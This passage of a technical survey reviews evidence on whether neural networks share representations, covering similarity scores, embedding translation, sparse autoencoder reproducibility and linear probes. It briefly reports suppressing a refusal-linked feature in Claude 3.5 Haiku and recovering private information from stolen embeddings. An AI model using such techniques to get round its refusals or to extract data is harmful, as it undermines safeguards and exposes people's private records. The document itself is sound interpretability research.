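Similarity scores can be high for networks that have nothing in common. If each network's activation on each input were d independent random numbers with equal variance, the expected centered kernel alignment (CKA) over n inputs would be roughly d/(n + d). That is about 0.8 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers these chance scores, but wider networks still tend to score higher by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score.

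Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, repeated the search for the best pair of layers, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

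In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that this comparison changed two things at once. CKA compares numerical similarities across all the data, while neighbour overlap is local and compares only which inputs are neighbours. They therefore linked all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible tree and counted the links that the two trees shared. Agreement on this global structure also survived the correction and generally rose with model size. When they also required the link lengths to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened.

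The difference between relations and distances matters for extraction. A rotation preserves distances, so two networks that agree on which inputs are related but not on the distances between them can't be rotations of each other. There may not even be a linear map between them, in which case no matrix can convert directions in one network into directions in the other.

Agreement about neighbours may also be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the data, and two networks may pick the same image of a car because there are few cars to choose from. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the collection to 15 million image–caption pairs, and the overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars available, the vision model's nearest neighbour could be a car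 in the same pose, while the language model's was a caption about the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the fall.

When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They would expect the shared categories from overlapping internet data. On a standard set of photographs, the three strongest patterns of variation accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. A stricter measure, which compares the ranking of all pairwise distances, gave 0.75 for those three patterns alone and 0.55 for the complete activations. A high CKA may therefore reflect a few broad distinctions, such as animals versus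 vehicles, and reveal little about more specific concepts.

Researchers also disagree about whether better language models still become more similar to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levelled off for recent ones when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that caption quality mattered. Across 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to vision models and general knowledge was 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human-written descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to about a tenth of their length. With good captions, the overlap between language and vision models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

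Herbst and colleagues also looked for the part of the activation that produces the similarity. About 100 dimensions captured most of the similarity, while the language models' activations have between 1,536 and 5,120. This narrows the search for shared concepts, but a 100-dimensional space still has 4,950 independent angles of rotation. For most models, they could also discard 60% of the variance without lowering the score, so a concept stored in the discarded part could be missing from the other network without affecting the score.

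Some critics object that the scores don't show what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for what determines a representation's content, so a spurious correlation could be mistaken for a genuine representation. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) notes that most of the evidence is observational and coarse, and that it reveals little about where alignment fails. Both objections apply to the gearbox. A network that tracked only a blend of velocity and temperature could closely match A in which gears it represents as similar, without representing either property separately.

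### Shared features that lower the score

A low score is also weak evidence, because superposition can make networks with the same features look different. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* derives the size of the effect. Suppose both networks store the same n uncorrelated features, with equal variance, in m neurons. The first network's activation is A₁z and the second's is A₂z, where z is the list of feature values. With enough inputs,

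CKA ≈ Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²)),

where G₁ = A₁ᵀA₁ and G₂ = A₂ᵀA₂ contain the inner products between feature directions, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score therefore depends on how the directions overlap as well as on which features the networks share.

If two networks represent the same n features in m neurons each, with directions that are random and independent, their CKA is roughly m/(m + n). For 1,000 features in 100 neurons, that is about 0.09. A suitable decoder could still recover every feature from either network if few enough were active at once. In simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the pairs that shared all of them packed their features into fewer neurons. The effect may be smaller in real networks, since similar training could lead them to similar arrangements.

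In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested whether separating superposed features raises similarity scores between networks. Neuron matching is especially sensitive to superposition. If a feature has its own neuron in one network but shares a neuron equally with two other features in the other, the correlation between the two neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

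The researchers trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial features, giving each network in a pair different random starting weights. In pairs with 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features, but almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. When the researchers compared the outputs of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, the matching score rose sharply for pairs with 16 or 32 neurons. It fell for pairs with eight, perhaps because those networks had few features in common.

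The results for image classifiers were more mixed. Sparse autoencoders raised the matching score in a late layer of ResNet50 but lowered it in a middle layer. In a vision transformer, they raised it in both layers tested. Fitted linear maps generally predicted the second network's neurons better when they used autoencoder features for the first network, but using autoencoder features for both networks usually made predictions worse. Longon and colleagues think this may be because the errors of the two autoencoders add up.

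They also predicted activity in the human visual system from the two classifiers. Autoencoder features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer. This suggests that the original scores understated what the networks and the brain have in common. But nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, and the autoencoders may have constructed useful new variables instead of recovering the ones the networks use.

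### The same outputs from different activations

Networks C and D can compute exactly the same function even though their CKA at this layer is 0.02. C's next layer can divide the first entry by ten and D's can divide the second, which gives both networks (ω, T). In any purely linear network, multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix M need not change the output, because the next layer's weights can undo M. CKA between the old and new activations is 1 if M is a rotation, but falls to about 0.1 if M greatly stretches one of 100 equally variable directions.

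Nonlinear networks can also agree in function when their internal representations are misaligned. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 papers as evidence, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Kumar and colleagues. Jenner and colleagues mention a 2023 study of networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a task similar to adding hours on a clock. The networks learned different representations, and in a different order, even when they had the same architecture and saw the training examples in the same order.

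Language models have less freedom than the linear example suggests. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) explains that many models divide an activation by its length before the next layer reads it. Stretching one axis changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, which a fixed matrix can't undo. With the most common kind of normalisation, the only linear changes that the next layer can absorb are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which are exactly the changes that CKA ignores.

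A low CKA between two such models therefore can't come from stretching alone. This does not help to locate concepts, because the models can still differ by a rotation, which is what hides velocity in network B. The argument also does not show that two models with the same outputs must be rotations of each other, since they may do different calculations in their middle layers.

### Translating without matching examples

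Fitting a map between two networks normally requires activations from both for the same inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that removes this requirement for embedding models. It learns to translate between two models using a million embeddings from each, all of different texts.

The translator uses small neural networks to convert both kinds of embedding into a common space and back. Other networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to produce translations that they misclassify as real. It must also recover the original embedding after a round trip and keep the inner products between embeddings similar to those in the target model. Removing either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy to zero in the pair tested.

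The researchers then translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the nearest match among 8,192 embeddings from the target model. Across 20 combinations of five text models, the nearest match was correct between 82% and 100% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the translated and correct embeddings was between 0.74 and 0.92. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

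The translator succeeded without being told which embeddings corresponded, probably because the clouds of embeddings have distinctive shapes that it can match. Round Gaussian clouds look the same however they are rotated, so their shapes wouldn't reveal the right alignment. But aligning two clouds doesn't identify what the axes of either represent, and the method's ability to translate between networks A and B doesn't depend on anyone knowing about velocity.

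Jha and colleagues extracted information from the translated embeddings using a second model that they could run themselves. They embedded a list of possible labels with that model and found the labels closest to each translated embedding. For tweets with 19 possible topics, the closest label was correct 24% to 38% of the time, about as often as when one model embedded both the tweets and the labels. For medical records, the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions included a correct one for 9% to 90% of records, depending on the models, compared with 76% to 100% without translation. They also reconstructed text from the embeddings of 50 company emails. For the best pair of models, another language model classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing information about the original.

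These results show that someone who steals a database of embeddings can learn what the documents behind it are about without access to the model that produced the embeddings. The researchers did not identify a direction for any topic or disease in the unknown model, examine its inner layers, or test what it used to produce the embeddings. The concept names came from the second model, which could embed both the label "asthma" and a patient's record.

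### Carrying a word's direction between models

Murphy and Brostow come closer to locating concepts, because they start from directions that already have names. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in a chosen layer most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They then used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one language model's word directions to another's, and tested it on 300 words left out of the fit.

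They added each rotated direction to the second model's activations and measured how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. Pushing a model towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". In the middle layers, these changes had a correlation of 0.78 with those produced by the second model's own direction for the same word. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85, and rotations fitted to shuffled words produced no positive correlation.

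The rotation also worked between text and images. The researchers took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text. They rotated it and added it to an image-describing model's representation of one half of a picture of two dogs. The image-describing model then described an elephant in that half. Across many such tests with other objects and several source models, it named the new object only in the altered half 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% without the change.

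The effect was much weaker in image classifiers trained without text. Rotated directions from language models had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions, and about two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related classes. This again suggests that agreement between vision and language is better for broad categories than for specific ones.

The method finds a direction that makes the model produce a word, which may differ from the direction along which the model stores the concept. If we change a layer's coordinates by multiplying its activations by a matrix M, Murphy and Brostow's word directions are multiplied by the transpose of M⁻¹ instead, and the two matrices are equal only when M is a rotation. The method also needs named outputs. Vision models without them had activations similar to those of language models, but did not appear to match them when the researchers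 compared directions by their effects.

### Where the results fall on the six-level scale

The scale introduced at the start of the report applies to claims about a particular feature, but a similarity score doesn't identify any feature. Without further evidence, even a perfect score doesn't show that either network represents velocity, because two networks could have perfectly matching representations that both leave velocity out. The other methods reach higher levels on the scale when a researcher names a concept, through labels or a model's vocabulary.

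| Result | Highest level it supports |
|---|---|
| High CKA or neighbour overlap | None for a named concept. A perfect CKA carries level 2, accessible, over to the second network if a linear readout already works in the first |
| Accurate linear map between networks | Level 2, for concepts already readable in one of them and preserved by the map |
| Successful stitching | Level 4, substitutable, for the activation as a whole and not for separate features |
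| Higher matching scores after using sparse autoencoders | Level 3, identified, only in small networks where the true features are known. In large ones, the scores are indirect evidence of shared features |
| Unpaired translation by Jha and colleagues | Level 2, for topics and diseases, with the accuracy given above |
| Rotated word directions of Murphy and Brostow | Level 5, causally used, in the limited sense that adding the direction changes the output as predicted. The model may rarely use that direction on ordinary inputs |
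| Identical outputs | None for the inner layers |

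## Do automatic feature-finding methods return the same features twice?

Similarity scores don't identify the directions of individual concepts. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find those directions without labels. If an autoencoder finds the features that a network uses, training it again on the same network should produce the same list, but it often produces a different one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

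As described earlier, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. In full, its encoder turns an activation h into the feature values

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc).

Each row of W_enc is a linear readout for one feature, and the constants in b_enc shift the readouts up or down. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature and b_dec is a constant. Training reduces the average of the loss

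L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (penalty on z).

The number α sets the weight of the penalty. The original version uses a ReLU for σ and the sum of the feature values as the penalty. A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies this limit across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

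In the gearbox example, network B represents a gear with velocity 3 and temperature 5 as (8, −2). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 1)/√2 for velocity and (1, −1)/√2 for temperature gives them the values 4.24 and 7.07. These values reconstruct the activation exactly, so the reconstruction error is 0. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × (4.24 + 7.07) = 1.13.

Researchers call the entries in the resulting dictionary "features" because they hope these are the features the network represents, but each entry is only an estimate.

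### Two runs on one network

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. Training the same autoencoder with two different seeds tests the extraction method. Both runs study the same network, so any disagreement between them must come from the method. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both runs could make the same mistake.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. The same features can appear in a different order in each autoencoder, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if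 it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two runs that each trained a dictionary of 131,000 features on one feedforward layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. Two runs on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, shared 42%. When features were paired between runs, most either matched closely or were unrelated. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the features in one run appeared in none of the other eight.

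Shared features were more interpretable on average, but many features without partners also scored well. To score a feature, one language model reads passages that activate it and writes a description, and a model then uses the description to guess which other passages activate it. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases that scored 0.87 out of 1. Its nearest available partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1.

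Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima in the loss where training can stop.

A feature that appears in only one run could be a real feature that the other run missed, or both runs could have captured the same information but divided it into different directions. Telling these two cases apart requires more runs and a closer look at the geometry of the features.

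### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For every feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

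Features varied widely around that average. About 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but that share levelled off at around 8%, even with ten billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training data.

The researchers tested how much each group mattered by removing its features from the reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Even so, removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions more when the researchers put the damaged reconstructions back into the model.

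The descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to phrases such as "as described above". Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 correctly classified it as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

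Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features explained nearly as much of the variation among another run's as among its own. This suggests that the runs often divide a shared subspace in different ways, the same ambiguity that makes network B hard to read.

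Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 80 features in general position in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds almost always found the 80, but the features they found for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Something similar may happen with the circles that represent weekdays and months, since an autoencoder can cover a circle with many different sets of directions.

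The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared subspace is also large. The unstable features filled about 60% of the layer and the stable ones about 80%, by a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions effectively fills. Knowing the subspace rules out some directions but leaves many to search.

### Why 30% and 75% are not rival estimates

A mean reappearance rate of 0.75 means that, on average, 75% of one run's features have a match in another run. This seems to contradict the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found an even higher rate, with matches for 94% of features when they compared autoencoders of the same size on GPT-2.

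| Study | Network | Features | Type | What must reach a cosine of 0.7 | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | TopK | Encoder and decoder directions | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | TopK | Encoder and decoder directions | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | TopK | Decoder direction | About 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | ReLU with a penalty | Decoder direction | 94% |

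The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result. The first two rows use a stricter rule, because two features can point in similar directions but have different encoders, and so be active on different inputs. The dictionaries also get smaller down the table, and smaller dictionaries agree more. Whether each feature must have its own partner seems not to matter. Paulo and Belrose tried the alternative rule, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, and in both studies the matches barely changed.

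None of these figures measures how repeatable sparse autoencoders are in general. They also all use the loose 0.7 threshold discussed earlier, and that looseness matters to anyone who wants to edit a network along the direction.

### Repeatable features can still be wrong

The type of autoencoder affects both how repeatable its features are and how accurately it reconstructs activations. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, only 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU autoencoder with about 62 active features per input, but it explained only 83% of the variance in the activations. A TopK autoencoder with 64 active features explained 89%, and 10% of its features were unstable. A JumpReLU autoencoder nearly combined these advantages, explaining 88% of the variance with 3% of its features unstable.

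In Tang and colleagues' experiments with known features, the autoencoder with an ordinary ReLU did far worse than those that kept only the largest values, although the figures above might seem to favour the ReLU version.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three features, although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth type recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and almost all the features they found were common.

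On GPT-2, BatchTopK was as repeatable as TopK, and JumpReLU was more repeatable. In a separate experiment on different data, both were much worse than TopK at recovering known features. Because the data differed, the comparison is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that the most repeatable method is the most accurate.

Runs can also agree because they started in the same place. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. They suspect that this partly explains another team's success in matching features between neighbouring layers. Shi and colleagues describe a method designed for stability that gave every run the same starting directions. Its advantage disappeared when the runs had independent starting points.

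### Larger dictionaries contain different features

An investigator has to choose the dictionary's size before training, and nobody knows how many features a network has. If autoencoders found the network's basic units, a larger dictionary would contain every feature in a smaller one, plus those the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

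Researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", which had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest dictionary. The next dictionary up had 1,536 features, of which 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, and adding all 657 to the smallest reduced its error by almost 10%. Other features increased the error because they duplicated information that the smaller dictionary already had.

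Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no separate feature for blue.

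The gearbox shows how the loss favours combinations. Representing the gear with velocity 3 and temperature 5 takes two features and gives a loss of 1.13. If the dictionary has room for a feature that points at (8, −2), the autoencoder can rebuild the activation with one value, 8.25, and the loss falls to 0.82. With a large enough dictionary, an autoencoder could learn features for particular kinds of gear and never isolate velocity.

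Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the correct original feature from five options 73% of the time.

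The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Shi and colleagues also point out that the experiment took apart the dictionary's directions without testing the network's activations or behaviour, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 itself builds "Einstein" from those parts.

Splitting can occur even when the data have no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data had exactly two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties.

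A specific feature can also take over part of a general feature's role, which researchers call absorption. Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B that detected words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word also carried information about its first letter. Someone who looked only at the words that activated the first feature would find nothing wrong with its label.

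### Good labels from untrained networks

Researchers often treat a clear description as evidence that a feature is real. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred.

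That last result suggests that an autoencoder can find a feature for a word without the network having learned anything about it, because even a random network normally gives the word the same initial representation each time. Heap and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. They did find a difference that the average scores didn't show. In later layers, features from trained networks responded to a wider range of words, while those from random networks mostly still responded to only one or a few.

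Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, this version did nearly as well as normal autoencoders on several standard tests:

| Test | Near-random directions | Normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
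| Detecting a named concept from one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Near-random" directions can still be partly learned. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. The encoder was also free to learn as usual. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the autoencoder explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal one, and it was worse at changing facts. Shi and colleagues add that frozen directions did markedly worse in a test of controlling a known mechanism in GPT-2. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

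Repeating the run can reveal a failure that description scores don't show. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the features could still get high description scores, but very few were stable across runs. The method therefore would not produce the trained GPT-2's stable features from just any network given the same text.

### Matching features between different networks

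Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for convergence between networks. The features they find in two networks may not match because the networks differ, or because the autoencoders differ even if the networks don't.

In an early study, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from two language models by how strongly their activity correlated on the same text. They then tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations in both models, using measures that ignore rotation. They reported high similarity between middle layers for several pairs of models, including Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

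Before measuring the geometry, the researchers discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, and kept only those that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens. The result therefore describes features that already seemed to correspond and can't show what fraction of all features the models share. The researchers also compared their scores with those for randomly shuffled pairs, which shows that the pairing matters but doesn't separate what the networks learned from regularities in the text.

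In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) measured how much the autoencoders themselves contribute to differences between the features found. They compared Pythia 160M, a transformer, which has direct access to earlier words, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. They repeated the comparison with a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

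| What differs from the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders' seed | 0.81 |
| The network's seed, and the autoencoders | 0.76 |
| The network's architecture, and the autoencoders | 0.74 |

The best matches between Pythia and Mamba fall short of a perfect correlation by 0.26 on average. A shortfall of 0.19 appears even when the network is exactly the same. Changing the architecture makes little difference beyond that, which is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis. (Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and so twice as many features to choose from, which probably raises its score a little.)

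The table also shows why a failed match is poor evidence against convergence. If two runs on the same network share only 30% of their features under some matching rule, a similar percentage for two different networks would be almost no evidence about whether the networks differ.

A successful match can also be misleading. The pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features that responded to a single token, such as a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Heap and colleagues found that untrained networks also yield single-token features, so two networks could share these just because they read the same text. Wang and colleagues didn't include an untrained network in any of their four main comparisons, so those comparisons don't show how much of the 0.74 comes from the text and the method.

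Peng and colleagues compared two embedding models, and their result looks less favourable, with only 8% of features having a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7. Their features describe whole texts instead of single tokens, and their dictionaries were larger, so both results could be right. The contrast fits Wang and colleagues' finding that simple features match best. The evidence for shared features is therefore weakest for complex concepts, including most of those that matter for alignment.

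Wang and colleagues have some evidence that depends less on matching. Mamba and transformers can both continue a repeated pattern, predicting "B" after reading "A B" and later "A". The researchers changed selected activations in Mamba and found that it does this much as transformers do. Both store information about neighbouring words together and retrieve it when the first word reappears, although Mamba stores it one position later. This suggests that they share a method of calculation, at least for this simple task.

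A stronger test of whether networks share features would match only the features that reappear in nearly every run on the same network, and would repeat the matching with untrained networks. If trained networks had more matches than untrained ones, the excess would be hard to explain by chance differences between runs or by the text alone.

### When stable features are enough

Many researchers who use sparse autoencoders don't need a unique list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they tested how well single features detected known properties, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied by dataset.

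One working feature may be enough for someone who wants to find a mechanism and change it. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly. When the researchers added a harmful intent to the questions, its accuracy fell to 48%. Suppressing a single feature linked to refusal brought it back to 93%. This is evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour on those questions, and it would still be evidence if another run split refusal into three features. The researchers did not check broadly for side effects.

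Gerasimov and colleagues made a more repeatable dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard one. It was slightly better at detecting concepts and had better descriptions, but was slightly worse on two tests of removing a concept. The further training also made some of its features less repeatable, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

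This defence works for people who want to discover something in a network, but not for those who want to rule something out. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify, for example, that it will never lie. For that purpose, a missing feature is as important as a wrong one. An investigator who finds no feature for deception in one run can't conclude that the network has none, because a run with a different seed might have turned one up.

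## Can a concept be located when people can label examples of it?

Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without labels. If people and a network share a concept, an investigator can instead label some examples of it and train a probe to predict the labels from the network's activations. The usual probe is logistic regression, which gives the probability of a "yes" label as

1 / (1 + exp(−(v·h + b))),

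where h is the activation, v is a list of weights with one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts v and b to fit the labels. If this works, v is a direction along which the investigator can read the concept. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for networks that classify images. Researchers now use them to look for properties such as truth and harmful intent in language models.

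### How many labels should it take?

If the network keeps the concept as a distinct variable, a few labels should be enough to pick it out. Suppose a layer represents a million yes-or-no variables, one of which is the concept, and the investigator can read them all. If the others are unrelated to the concept, each has an even chance of matching each label, so every labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong variables. After 30 examples, the chance that even one wrong variable still matches every label is less than one in a thousand.

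Labels are much weaker evidence for someone who doesn't have the list of variables. A linear probe on a layer with 4,096 entries can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on 4,097 examples.

In a reply to Wentworth, Jenner proposed first finding good abstractions inside the network, then using the examples that trigger each one to identify it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a few examples should be enough, but only if the investigator starts from a part of the network that really is a natural abstraction. The examples that activate an arbitrary neuron may have no single concept in common.

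Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. If the features found by a sparse autoencoder are the network's own concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should need fewer labels than a probe that can use any direction. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and trained both kinds of probe on the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the best method on one part of the data and scored it on another. They did this first with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and then without them.

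Including the autoencoder probes gave no average improvement for any number of training examples between 2 and 1,024, and it didn't help when one answer was much rarer than the other. This doesn't refute Jenner's proposal, because there are good reasons to doubt that autoencoder features meet his condition. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a network's true features might improve probes only slightly.

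### When several variables fit the labels

The calculation with a million variables assumed that the wrong ones were unrelated to the concept. A wrong variable that matches the label on 99% of examples has a 74% chance of matching it on all of the first 30. More labels will never rule out a wrong variable that matches on every example people can label.

Suppose network A from the gearbox example stores velocity and temperature as (ω, T), and every labelled gear comes from a cold workshop where only friction heats it, so that T = 2ω in suitable units. A velocity probe could read ω, T/2, or any weighted average of the two, and be correct on every labelled gear. For a gear in a warm engine room with ω = 3 and T = 10, the probe that reads ω would give 3 and the probe that reads T/2 would give 5.

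The training method then determines which probe the investigator gets. Many methods penalise large weights, and the smallest weights that fit the workshop data are (0.2, 0.4). With these weights, the probe outputs 0.2ω + 0.4 × 2ω = ω in the workshop, but 4.6 for the gear in the engine room. The penalty puts more weight on temperature because temperature varies more, regardless of what the labels mean.

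Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single autoencoder feature had an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In the dataset, ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels also responded most strongly to punctuation.

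A probe can also find a variable that is narrower than the concept. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations of them. It did not respond to the French phrase.

### The diamond in the vault

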